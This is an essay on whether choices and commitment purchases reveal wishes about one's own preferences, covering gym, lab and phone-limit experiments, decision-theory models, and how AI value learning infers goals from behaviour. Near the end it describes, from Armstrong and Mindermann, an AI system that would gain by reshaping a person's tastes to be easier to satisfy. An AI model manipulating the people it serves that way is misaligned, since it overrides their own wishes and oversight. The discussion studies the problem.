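In the last of three rounds of the experiment, Carrera and colleagues gave the 12-visit contract to randomly chosen members, including some who had turned it down. The contract raised attendance substantially in both groups, by 3.51 visits among members who had wanted it and 4.04 among those who had not. Wanting the contract therefore did not predict a larger response to it.

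Of the members who took up the contract, 35% missed the target. Some may have known when they signed that they might miss it. Detkova, in a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, describes this as planning for the possibility of failure, in which a person signs while recognising that breaking the contract will be best in some circumstances. A broken contract therefore doesn't prove that signing it was a mistake.

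Even so, the contracts seem to have left the members who took them worse off on average. To estimate the effect on welfare, Carrera and colleagues fitted a model in which members give future benefits only a fraction of their proper weight when deciding whether to go. The fraction averaged 0.55, though members expected it to be 0.84. Members who took up the contracts had only slightly lower figures than others. Judged by the preferences they held in advance, those who took the 8-visit contract lost the equivalent of $7.91 each, compared with $18.69 for the 12-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit contract.

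If the money that members forfeit goes to someone else, and so isn't a loss to society as a whole, the contracts bring a small social gain because the extra exercise is worth more than the effort it takes. But in the model, paying every member $1.90 per visit would raise average attendance as much as the 12-visit contract, with greater health benefits and less effort.

The calculation also assumes that the view people hold in advance is the right one, a standard that some economists dispute. For Kling's drinker, it would mean treating the morning preference as the correct one. And a contract can harm someone whose wish is real. A person who wants to exercise more and overestimates her willpower might sign, miss the target and lose $80. Her loss would be good evidence that she should not have signed, but it would do little to show that her wish was not real.

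### A story that people chose not to be able to read

The gym experiment shows that demand for commitment can be mostly uninformative about self-control. In a different setting, Toussaert (2018) found in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* that demand for commitment was consistent with what people believed about themselves and what they later did.

Toussaert brought 120 people into a laboratory at New York University. They first wrote down the strangest thing that had ever happened to them, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. For about 45 minutes, they then watched a number that changed every second and reported it at five random moments, for $2 per correct answer. Anyone who read the winning story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

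Before the task, subjects ranked three menus. One removed access to the story, one guaranteed it, and one left the decision until later. Subjects were more likely to get a menu they ranked higher, but half the time the computer ignored the ranking and let them decide later. This let Toussaert see what people did when they faced a temptation they had asked to have removed.

The most common ranking, given by 36% of subjects, put no access first, the open choice second and guaranteed access last. This is the pattern in the bottom row of the salad and burger table, where the person expects to resist but would rather not have to. If people had ranked the menus at random, about 8% would have given it. When Toussaert counted a preference as strict only if the subject would also give up money or work extra minutes for it, the 36% fell to 23%. Only 2.5% of subjects gave the ranking of someone who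 expects to give in.

The subjects' beliefs and behaviour supported these rankings. Of the 43 people who gave the most common ranking, only one predicted that a person with the same ranking would read the story. Of the 27 who then faced the open choice, only one read it, compared with 25% of the other subjects who faced that choice.

The temptation may also have made those who resisted it perform worse. Of the subjects who had no access, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those with the open choice. After Toussaert adjusted for differences in what subjects had asked for, the gap was still 19 percentage points, but the sample was too small to estimate it precisely.

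Toussaert's design included an option similar to the opposite contracts in the gym study. Subjects could ask to be committed to reading the story, but only 4% gave the mirror image of the most common ranking. They could also ask to keep their options open, which 34% ranked first. Demand for restriction was thus concentrated on the kind the theory predicts. The choices may also have been easier to judge than a month of gym visits, since the temptation was less than an hour away and subjects had already practised the task.

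The sums were small, however. Even in the group with the most common ranking, 42% would pay nothing to replace the open choice with no access, and the average payment was 14 cents. These subjects also probably did not want to be less curious. Reading the story was a bad idea mainly because it reduced their pay and distracted them from the task. If they could have read it afterward without losing pay, many would probably have been glad to. Toussaert found that they really did want to be spared a temptation for 45 minutes, but such a wish might well disappear under the equal-price test.

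### Limits on phone use

People who wish they cared less about their phones have a more lasting problem. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones between March and July 2020. Everyone installed an app that recorded their screen time, and a randomly chosen group could use it to set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, some people could get more by waiting up to 20 minutes, while others could not extend the limit.

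Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. In the final three weeks, 78% of the group still had limits that would have reduced their earlier use, although nobody paid them to keep any. When the researchers offered people money to lose access to the limits for three weeks, they gave up $4.20 on average to keep it. About 58% gave up some money, and 20% gave up more than $10.

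The noise that Carrera and colleagues found at the gym could also have affected these results, but Allcott and colleagues give three reasons to think it mattered less. Their participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for weeks, whereas the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. A separate measure, based on how much people would pay for a reward for using their phones less, implied even larger self-control problems. Finally, people who used the limits more also reported more signs of addiction and more desire to cut down, whereas such relationships were weak at the gym.

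The first reason seems the strongest. Someone who sets a limit by mistake will probably notice when it locks her out of Instagram, and she can change it for the next day. The third reason is a little weaker, because a person eager to please researchers might both complain about her phone and use the tool they gave her.

The high take-up may also partly reflect how the surveys presented the limits. At the start, only 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits, and 34% were not interested at all. The surveys then asked each person in the limit group to name a limit for each app and encouraged them to set it. Allcott and colleagues expect that the effects would have been smaller without this guidance. Participants' willingness to give up money and their continued use of the limits are therefore more informative than the share who set one.

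The study didn't offer an opposite tool, such as one that penalised people for using Facebook too little, though this would have been a useful check. Only 0.5% of participants said they used their phones too little, so almost anyone who paid for such a tool would have been making a mistake or trying to please the researchers.

People also wanted to use some apps less, rather than their phones as a whole. With the limits, they moved about 12 of the 22 minutes to other apps, on which they had been less likely to set limits. Hearing "I wish I cared less about my phone" might therefore mislead a listener into picturing someone who would rather be reading a book.

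In the same experiment, a second randomly chosen group was offered $2.50 for each hour of reduced use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the reward ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. A temporary reward for changing what people do may therefore change what they later want to do. Stigler and Becker would say that the habit weakened while tastes, in their broader sense, stayed the same. Either way, these people had less reason to keep wishing that they wanted their phones less.

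Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately. They also learned of the reward three weeks before it began, so they could have made the money easier to earn by weakening the habit in advance. In those three weeks they cut their use by only about 5 minutes a day, which was barely distinguishable from zero. Most of them did not start early even though they knew how to change the desire and had a financial reason to do it, so a failure to work on a desire in advance is weak evidence that a person is content with it.

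In *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song draw lessons for regulation from the same experiment. The brief shows that they stand by their findings, but it isn't a replication.

### How much depends on the way researchers ask?

A new experiment may help explain why the gym and phone results differ. Its plan, *How Robust is Commitment Demand?* (Suchy and Toussaert, November 2024), counts more than 50 studies of how many people accept commitments, with rates from 11% to 93%. Some of this variation must come from differences between savings accounts, diets and gyms, but some may come from how the studies measure take-up. Take-up tends to be highest when people rank options, lower when they choose directly, and lowest when they state a price. The studies also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

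Suchy and Toussaert plan to separate these explanations by asking the same people about their preferences in several ways. Participants on a five-day diet that restricts meat and carbohydrates will consider seven versions of a website for ordering meals, which differ only in the kinds of meal they display. They will rank the versions, put a price on them and choose between pairs, then do all three again. Half of the participants will later order five meals from a version that depends on their answers. A person can ask for more options in one comparison and fewer in another, so the design doesn't push people towards restriction.

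If the three methods gave similar answers, and people repeated their answers the second time, it would be harder to dismiss demand for commitment as noise. Consistent answers would still not be conclusive, since a person can make the same mistake twice. If people wanted the cakes hidden when they ranked the versions but not when they priced them, a single signature would be very weak evidence of the wish.

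### What a payment adds to a statement

Suppose that after hearing Dana's wish, a listener thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she believes an active life is better. Dana then signs a contract to go to the gym 12 times this month. If 60% of people who hold that view would sign, and 45% of people who don't would sign too, the chance rises only to 40%. If careful questions and a real cost reduced the 45% to 10%, the chance would rise to 75%. These rates are invented, but they show why the size of the cost matters less than whether it deters people who don't hold the view.

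Offering the opposite contract is the most direct way to estimate how many people sign for other reasons. It works better for a group than for Dana alone, since her refusal to sign up for fewer visits doesn't prove that her first signature was well considered. It would help more to ask her again after a month under the contract, or to ask her beforehand how often she expects to go with and without it and compare her answers with what she does. If she expects to go just as often without the contract, she has no obvious reason to want it.

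The listener should also keep the offer private, because signing up for the gym in front of colleagues may earn the same approval as praising exercise. A rich person can risk $80 on a passing mood, but a poor person may be unable to risk it however strong her wish is. Refusing a contract is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and it is weaker still because anyone may need to change her plans. Dana might refuse because her mother is ill and she can't predict the month ahead.

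With these controls in place, Dana's paying to limit her choices can be good evidence that she wants to go to the gym more often than she expects to. She may still want this only for her health, so the listener would also need the equal-price test. She may also want to have gone but not care whether she enjoys it. To find out, the listener would have to offer to sell her a liking for exercise, which nobody can do at present.

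## Can choices alone reveal a preference over preferences?

Without a purchase that directly shows how much Dana wants to like exercise, economists who would rather not rely on her word have to infer the preference from her other choices. To do that, they need a definition that ties the preference to something observable and allows for the possibility that she doesn't have it.

### Judging a choice by what it gives up

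*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. The data are pairs (x, A), where x is the option someone chose and A is the menu they chose it from. An observer, Amy, ranks these pairs by what they reveal about the chooser, Bob, who may be Amy herself. Suppose Amy wants a business partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when $30 was available. Amy should prefer the first candidate, who chose the larger amount available, even though the second got more money.

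Ji begins by assuming that Amy doesn't care what Bob ends up with. The main axiom, called Relativity, holds that any two menus each contain an option such that choosing one is exactly as good as choosing the other. It follows that all choices from menus with a single option count the same, because Bob gave nothing up. Together with the usual assumptions of expected utility theory, this gives Amy's ranking the form

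V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

where v is the ranking that Amy thinks Bob should ideally have, and r(A) is a reference option against which she judges his choice from A. Ji interprets a positive result as pride and a negative one as guilt or disappointment.

In one of Ji's examples, two parents both give homework an ideal value of 10 and television a value of 0. The strict parent compares the child's choice with the best option on the menu, so homework scores 0 and television −10. The lenient parent compares it with the worst option, so homework scores 10 and television 0, and only this parent can be proud of the child's choice.

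Ji points out that with one fixed menu, a ranking of preferences looks just like an ordinary ranking of options. To tell them apart, an observer has to see how Amy judges choices from different menus.

The definition also covers only part of what people wish for. In an earlier draft of the paper, Ji (2024) separates second-order preferences, which concern behaviour, from second-order desires, which concern a state of mind. If Dana makes herself go to the gym every evening, she behaves like a person who prefers exercise, but she may still wish she liked it. Ji's model can represent "I wish I chose exercise" better than "I wish I liked exercise".

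### Why would anyone remove the best outcome?

Pride usually requires a sacrifice, and a better menu can take the sacrifice away. Ji shows this with a dictator game, an experiment in which one person, the dictator, decides how to divide money with a passive recipient. This dictator expects to act selfishly but thinks it better to be fair. Let u, the preference he expects to have, be the dollars he keeps, and let v, his ideal, be the dollars the recipient gets. Ji borrows the formula for the reference value from the menu model of temptation:

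v(r(A)) = highest (v + u) − highest u

The table writes each division with the dictator's dollars first.

| Menu | Choice | Ideal value | Reference value | Worth of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) or (6, 4) | (5, 5) | 5 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 1 |
| (5, 5) or (6, 4) | (6, 4) | 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 |
| (5, 5), (6, 4) or (7, 7) | (7, 7) | 7 | 14 − 7 = 7 | 0 |
| (5, 5), (6, 4) or (7, 7) | (5, 5) | 5 | 14 − 7 = 7 | −2 |

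On the short menu, he can be proud of giving up a dollar to be fair. The longer menu includes (7, 7), which is better for both people, so he gives up nothing by taking it and has no reason to be proud. If he cared only about the act of choosing, he would be better off without (7, 7) on the menu.

Real dictators also care about money, and Ji adds the value of the outcome to the model. Suppose a dollar of his own is worth 1 to the dictator and each unit in the last column is worth 3. The short menu is then worth 5 + 3 = 8 and the longer one 7, so he would remove (7, 7) if he could do it in private. If the extra option were (8, 8), he would be indifferent, and if it were any better, he would keep it.

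In the standard menu models, nobody removes an option that is best by every standard they hold. If dictators reliably removed such an option in private, that would be good evidence for Ji's account. But if they kept it, Ji's account could still be right, because they might value their pride less than the money.

### What would refute the model?

Ji proposes a more direct test, in which the recipient chooses the dictator. The recipient cares only about money and knows that the dictator will divide it either (5, 5) or (6, 4). He sees the menu each of five candidates had in an earlier game and what each chose from it. According to the model, he should rank first the candidate who chose (5, 5) over (6, 4), and last the one who chose (6, 4) over (5, 5). The other three should tie in the middle. One took (7, 7) from the longer menu, one had only (5, 5) available, and one had only (6, 4).

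This prediction would fail if recipients consistently favoured the candidate who had no alternative to (5, 5) over the one who had no alternative to (6, 4), and Relativity would then be false for them. The model also assumes that the ideal doesn't depend on the menu. A recipient who judged choosing x to be better than choosing y from one menu, but worse from another, would violate that assumption.

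But a recipient could satisfy every axiom without having any view about what people should want, if he prefers a fair dictator only because that dictator will give him $5 instead of $4. If both divisions paid him $5, he would have no reason to rank the candidates, so his ranking fails the equal-price test. The experiment can show whether people judge choosers in the way Ji describes, but not that anyone has a preference over their own preferences.

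### When choosing feels different from receiving

Ji acknowledges a further problem with choosing a menu privately. A dictator who removes (7, 7) has chosen to leave both people with less, and may feel responsible for that instead of proud of being fair. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, call the general difficulty the non-comparability problem. If choosing produces its own feelings, choosing an option is a different experience from being given it. Choices therefore don't show what a person would like others to choose for her.

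The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin give the example of Norma, who divides money with a friend. She is selfish but can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has $10 to divide. Receiving all of it from someone else would be worth 10 to her, and receiving half would be worth 5. If she could have shared and didn't, guilt would subtract 8, so keeping everything would be worth only 2. She therefore shares equally. If we offer to hand the decision to someone who will certainly give her everything, she refuses, because she could have kept the decision and shared, and so would feel just as guilty.

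Fay simply likes fairness. An equal split is worth 5 to her and having everything is worth 2, whoever decides. She and Norma make the same choice every time. But if someone else gave each of them everything, Norma would get 5 more than from an equal split and Fay would get 3 less. Norma might sincerely say "I wish I cared less about sharing", but her choices would not distinguish her from Fay, who has no such wish.

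The algebra is short. Let U(X, x) be the value of choosing x from the options X. Add any amount W(X) that depends on the options but not on the choice:

Ũ(X, x) = U(X, x) + W(X)

Both formulas give the same best choice from each X, so we can't tell them apart by observing choices. For Norma and Fay, W is 8 when having everything is the only possibility and 0 otherwise.

Some economists try to solve this problem by letting people choose their menus, or choose among menus of menus. Bernheim and colleagues prove that this doesn't help if people can have separate feelings about choosing at each stage. However many stages an economist observes, a person's choices are consistent with any ranking she might have of outcomes that someone else picks for her. The economist can assume that feelings about choosing no longer matter at the highest stage, but can't test that assumption with choices up to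 that stage. So a woman who pays to have the burger taken off the menu may partly be paying for the satisfaction of having removed it.

Bernheim and colleagues therefore add reports of feelings to the data on choices. In 2021, 2,800 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk completed their study, and the analysis excluded 60 of them. Participants acted as dictators, received divisions picked by a computer, and in some cases could quietly opt out of the dictator game for a payment. After each decision, they rated seven feelings, including guilt, pride and overall satisfaction. The share of dictators who chose the more equal division was lowest, at 32%, when they could either take $2 and let the other person have 50 cents or take $4 and leave the other person nothing. It was highest, at 83%, when they could either split the money at $2 each or take $2.50 and leave the other person nothing.

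The researchers estimated from the dictators' choices how much each feeling mattered. Moving guilt from its lowest to its highest rating made people about 13 percentage points less likely to choose an option, with happiness and satisfaction held constant. They then applied these weights to the feelings people reported when the computer decided. By this measure, participants were better off with a given division when the computer had picked it without showing them the alternatives than when they had picked it themselves, and the difference was larger for unequal divisions. An economist who looked only at choices would therefore overestimate how much people gain from being assigned an equal division, and could even get the direction of their preference wrong.

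This is the best evidence that Norma's problem is real. Weights estimated from the opt-out games also predicted choices in the dictator games well, so the method is stable enough to be useful. But it assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states, so it cannot represent someone who wants to be fair and not just to feel fair. It also treats guilt as bad for people because they avoid it when they choose, even if they would want to keep the capacity for it. Ji describes a mother who knows that if she asks her child to tidy his room, he will play with his phone instead and feel guilty. Tidying the room herself and saying nothing would be better for his immediate welfare, but she may ask him anyway because she thinks the guilt will help him grow up.

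### Can a group reveal what one person can't?

*Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) proposes a rival set of axioms for identifying meta-preferences from agreement between people. Silva-Leander wanted a foundation for Sen's capability approach, which assesses how well people live by what they are able to do and be, not by their utility. In this model, a choice can come from self-centred motives, which include sympathy, or from reasoned ones, which Silva-Leander identifies with Sen's rankings of preferences. For example, a person may give to charity to gain goodwill or to meet what she sees as an obligation. Silva-Leander concludes that one person's choices can't reveal which kind of motive led to them.

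A group's choices may reveal more than one person's. People's selfish interests seldom all align, so a wide consensus probably has another source. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a group shares a reasoned preference for x. Each member also has a separate 50% chance of wanting x for selfish reasons, and anyone with either motive chooses it. If we see one person choose x, each motive has a 67% chance of being present, so the choice isn't evidence for one over the other. If five people all choose x, the chance of a shared reasoned preference is 97%, and the chance that all five wanted x for selfish reasons is only 6%.

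The numbers are invented, but Silva-Leander proves in general that the probability of a reasoned preference never falls as the group that agrees gets larger. A second set of axioms ranks agreements only by how many people share them. Silva-Leander accepts the awkward consequence that a decision in India would carry more weight than one in almost any other democracy.

The argument requires selfish motives to be independent of one another, but prices and constraints often make them move together. If five colleagues all skip a gym because it closes at six, the calculation would wrongly indicate reasoned agreement. Advertising and fear of disapproval can produce the same error. Silva-Leander does require that nobody was coerced or deceived and that everyone had enough information, but admits that these conditions may never hold in practice.

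Much of the answer also follows from the definitions alone. Silva-Leander defines meta-preferences as rankings that everyone in a group shares, so Dana can't have one about her own evenings unless others have it too. And the model assumes that when someone takes x and leaves y, neither her self-centred ranking nor her reasoned one strictly favours y. This assumption rules out Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wanting not to want it. The approach suits constitutions and public budgets, Silva-Leander's own examples, much better than it suits a person in conflict with herself.

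### Is there a rational agent inside?

Ji, Bernheim and colleagues, and Silva-Leander all assume there is a definite ranking to find. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned a similar assumption in behavioural economics. Experiments had shown that people's choices depend on things that should be irrelevant. In one, by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a snack to receive a week later, and whether they picked chocolate or an apple depended on what time of the afternoon they were asked. Many economists treated such choices as errors and looked for the preferences that would remain once the errors were removed. Philosophers call this preference purification.

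Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, reports an objection from Infante and his co-authors that purification makes sense only if we imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. No plausible psychological theory supports the existence of such an agent. Without one, purification has nothing to recover, and economists are only adjusting people's choices to fit their own model.

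The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can often tell what someone would prefer if she were rational without supposing that there is a rational agent inside her. He describes a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar is bad for it, but goes on sugar binges and regrets them right afterwards. It seems safe to say that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Infante and his co-authors answered with counterexamples. Hausman's case is persuasive mainly because everything except the binges suggests that she would choose fruit. It helps much less with Jane, who calmly defends choosing cake.

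Beck agrees with the critics that there is no inner agent, but thinks preferences can be purified without one. On Beck's account, purified preferences are those a person would have if her attitudes met certain consistency requirements that she accepts. The account defines them by what would follow from consistency, so no hidden mechanism has to produce them. Beck admits that the account has its own difficulties, and proposes to ease them by treating preferences only as evidence of what is good for a person.

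This answers the charge of bad psychology. But a worker could be consistent by choosing the apple every time or the chocolate every time, so consistency doesn't settle which to choose. Likewise, a woman who resolves not to eat cake but eats it at lunch could become consistent by giving up either the cake or the resolution.

### Asking people which choices they stand by

A natural way to decide between conflicting preferences is to ask which one the person would rather have. In *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, Ferreira argues for something close to this, proposing to call an action a mistake only if the person herself judges it to be one. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking the wrong way, and all of them would call that a mistake. But someone who breaks a diet to eat an ice cream may later decide that the diet never reflected who she wanted to be. If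 she identifies with the preference behind her action, Ferreira calls that preference "reflexive", even if it makes her choices inconsistent.

Ferreira also extends the criticism of the inner agent to economists who don't claim that a patient, far-sighted self exists inside the person, but still use its preferences as the standard for what is best for her. Ferreira describes this as judging her by an outer rational agent, who may want things she has never wanted. For example, someone who gives extra weight to the present may be proud of living that way.

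The proposal uses information that choices can't provide. Suppose one man buys meat for ten years and then buys only vegetables, while another buys no alcohol for ten years and then buys whisky every week. Each man's purchases are consistent within each period but not across the two, so an economist can infer that each man's preferences changed once. The economist can't learn that the first man became a vegetarian on principle, or that the second had a relapse he hates, without asking them.

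Ferreira would use people's answers about which preference they would rather have when their choices don't settle which option is better for them. Under a rule proposed by Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, x is better for a person than y only if she never chooses y when x is available. The rule can't rank the two for someone who sometimes chooses each when both are available, but her own view of the two preferences could. Using choices first and answers second seems sensible. But her answer is a higher-order wish like any other, so it needs the same tests for price, approval and the opposite wish. And if we assume that her second-order preferences are stable when her first-order ones are not, we have only moved the inner agent up a level. Ferreira avoids this by allowing both kinds of preference to change with experience.

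### Does Kara have a reason to spend?

Even if we know that a person has a second-order preference, it may not give her a reason to do what it favours. Suppose Kara prefers saving her money to spending it now, but would prefer to prefer spending, perhaps because she finds her own thrift joyless. On one view, the higher preference overrules the lower one, so she should spend. On a weaker view, it gives her some reason to spend.

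Both views seem mistaken, because Kara doesn't yet have the preference that she would like to have. If she spends now, she will part with the money and enjoy it about as little as she expects to. Jeffrey's idea that preferences can take other preferences as their objects helps to show why. We can include her taste in the description of each outcome and give each combination an invented value:

| | She prefers saving | She prefers spending |
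|---|---|---|
| She saves | 7 | 4 |
| She spends | 3 | 10 |

With her present taste, saving is worth 7 and spending 3, so she should save. But if she had the other taste and acted on it, that would be worth 10, so she has a reason to do anything that would change her taste, as long as the drawbacks amount to less than 3. She might take a holiday with friends who enjoy spending. She might even have a reason to spend a little, if practice would teach her to like it.

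In this sense, Kara's second-order preference reduces to an ordinary preference, provided that outcomes include what she is like as well as what she has. It is one more thing she wants and can weigh against the rest. The philosopher Gary Watson made a similar point against Frankfurt in 1975, arguing that adding second-order desires to a conflict only increases the number of contenders. Kara's shopping, like Tom's, covers only the left-hand column, where she has her present taste. To learn about the right-hand column, we would need to see what she gives up to change her taste.

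A second-order preference is also not always a considered judgement. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagined wanting a Porsche, wanting not to want one, and concluding that he should get rid of the second desire because it was spoiling his fun. Kara might likewise decide on reflection that her thrift is fine and that the problem is her envy of her friends.

### If there is no stable preference to find

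The doubt about inner agents applies to second-order preferences too. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim draws on research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when they face a decision, and argues that this seriously challenges the view that rationality requires coherence among all of a person's beliefs and desires. If Kara constructs her answer when asked, there may be no settled answer for a better test to find.

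Findings about behaviour, such as those on phone limits and gym contracts, would still hold, because they don't depend on what people really wanted. The non-comparability problem would also remain, since an economist can't determine a person's welfare from her choices alone even when she has a perfectly stable utility function. If she doesn't have one, the economist has even less basis for judging her welfare.

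Welfare estimates would do worse. If gym members had no settled view in advance, the dollar losses that Carrera and colleagues calculated would measure only the difference between two passing views. Ji's theorem would still be mathematically valid, but the ideal ranking it recovers might describe only a person's judgements at the time. The equal-price test would still have a modest use, since it could show that Tom's wish for beer, as he expresses it today, depends on the price of wine.

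Researchers can measure how stable a wish is by asking about it again on another day and in different words. Stability matters more for a wish about tastes than for a wish about lunch. Kara can choose again tomorrow if she orders the wrong dish on a whim, but if someone changes her taste because of a passing wish, she may no longer want to change it back.

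## How do value-learning methods treat meta-preferences?

An AI system that misreads Kara's choices may act on the mistake, for instance by investing money she would be happier spending, whereas an economist who misreads them gets her welfare wrong in a paper. Yet most value-learning methods start from choices, as revealed preference did. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that strategies for aligning AI with human values still tend to assume that preferences are concrete expressions of those values.

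### How does a system infer goals from behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to choose actions that produce a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from a person's actions. The system assumes some procedure by which people choose actions given a reward function, calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each candidate function, and favours the candidates that make those actions likely.

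The most common assumption, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is Boltzmann rationality. People usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, and they slip less often when more is at stake. The probability of choosing c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the expected value of c to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always chooses the best option.

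Suppose a man drinks on 90% of evenings. He is nine times as likely to drink as to abstain, so

β × (U(drink) − U(abstain)) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

If the system assumes that β is 1, it concludes that drinking is worth 2.2 units more to him than abstaining, and if it assumes that β is 2, it concludes that the difference is 1.1. The system can infer only the product of β and this difference from his behaviour, but for any positive β it will conclude that he prefers to drink.

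Only random slips cancel out in the long run. If the man is bad at refusing a drink and regrets it each morning, his slips all go the same way, and the system will count every relapse as more evidence that he likes drinking. After a thousand evenings, it will assign this a very high probability. Some researchers therefore build known biases into the model, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer the bias along with the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of known biases may leave out an important one.

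Researchers have extended the Boltzmann formula to what people say, including the comparisons between answers that companies use to train chat assistants. A system could therefore treat Dana's statement "I wish I liked exercise" as another noisy choice, made because it served some purpose. But the system would need a model of the purposes people use such sentences for. The reward function also can't represent her wish unless the description of each situation includes her tastes, as Kara's table did. Otherwise the designers must use the wish another way, perhaps as evidence that her evenings on the sofa are mistakes.

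### The man who always drinks

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that better lists of biases can't solve the problem on their own. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions, including all the person's biases. The policy, π, is what the person would do in every possible situation. A pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so observing more behaviour couldn't help.

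Take a man who can only drink or abstain, and who always drinks. At least three pairs fit him:

| Reward for drinking | Reward for abstaining | Planner | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | chooses the highest reward | drinks |
| −1 | 0 | chooses the lowest reward | drinks |
| 0 | 0 | drinks whatever the rewards are | drinks |

The man in the first row loves drinking and chooses what he wants, while the man in the second hates drinking and always chooses the opposite of what he wants. A helpful system would give the first man another drink and keep alcohol away from the second, but it can't tell them apart by watching what they do. The same ambiguity arises in the Boltzmann formula if β can be negative. With β at −1, the man who drinks on 90% of evenings values abstaining 2.2 units more than drinking.

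Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for every policy there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By this measure, the first two rows of the table are about equally simple. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

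(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs cancel, and adding them takes very little code. So for any sensible account of what a person wants, there is another of similar length in which the person wants the exact opposite.

Simplicity may favour the absurd accounts. Any pair that reproduces the man's behaviour must contain enough information to generate his policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pair in the third row adds almost nothing to the policy, while a believable account has to add much more, including the strength of each bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, since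 nobody has a precise definition of a believable account. The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture, though it does assume a programming language in which reversing a sign is easy.

The result still holds when the drinker's wish is added to the data. Saying "I wish I did not want to drink" every morning is something he does, so his policy already includes it. In one compatible pair, he hates drink, fails to resist it and speaks honestly. In another, he loves drink and enjoys the sympathy he gets for expressing regret. Caplan and Alexander disagreed about much the same two explanations.

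### What breaks the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's values or rationality that it can't learn from observation. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often the same ones. For example, a reply under Armstrong's forum post *Resolving human values completely and adequately* says almost everyone thinks people are less rational when drunk. A system that assumed this would believe what Kling's drinker says in the morning. But the reply adds that drink can also suppress other kinds of irrationality, such as social phobia, which makes the assumption less decisive.

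Another way is to watch people pursue a goal that the observer already knows. Suppose the man wants money and gets $10 for pressing the left of two buttons. If he presses it, he isn't choosing the lowest reward, at least with buttons. The system can rule out the second row of the table if it assumes that he uses the same planner when deciding whether to drink. That is a large assumption, because someone can be sensible about everything except alcohol.

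A system might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat it, but he has been betting as if he had them. She can call, which means matching his bet, or fold. She calls, either because she wants to win the money or because she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win it. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but we could tell which one she has if we could read her reasoning as a program. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when the chance is below half, she wants to flatter him.

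This works only if we know what each part of the program represents. A programmer can label variables "cards" and "Bob's behaviour", but Alice's brain has no such labels. Researchers would have to work out which brain activity represents what, and that requires further assumptions.

Even a system that has good reason to believe it knows a person's goals might do better by its own reckoning if it changed them. Suppose that serving Dana's present tastes is worth 10. The system could instead give her a taste that is very easy to satisfy. There is a 1% chance that the new taste is what counts, in which case the result is worth 100, and a 99% chance that her old tastes still count, in which case it is worth 9.5. The expected value is

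0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4

so the system would change her. The numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Mindermann derive the same incentive in general terms. It resembles the preference shop, except that Dana isn't the one choosing. A statement such as "I wish I were easier to please" would make the change look like a service to her, which is a strong reason to find out first what she meant.

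### The people we wished we were

The idea of letting people's wishes about themselves guide an AI system predates most of this work. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a future superintelligent AI should aim to do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". Where people's extrapolated wishes conflicted or were unpredictable, the AI would mostly hold back.

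In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If we give him box A, we follow his request but he doesn't get the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

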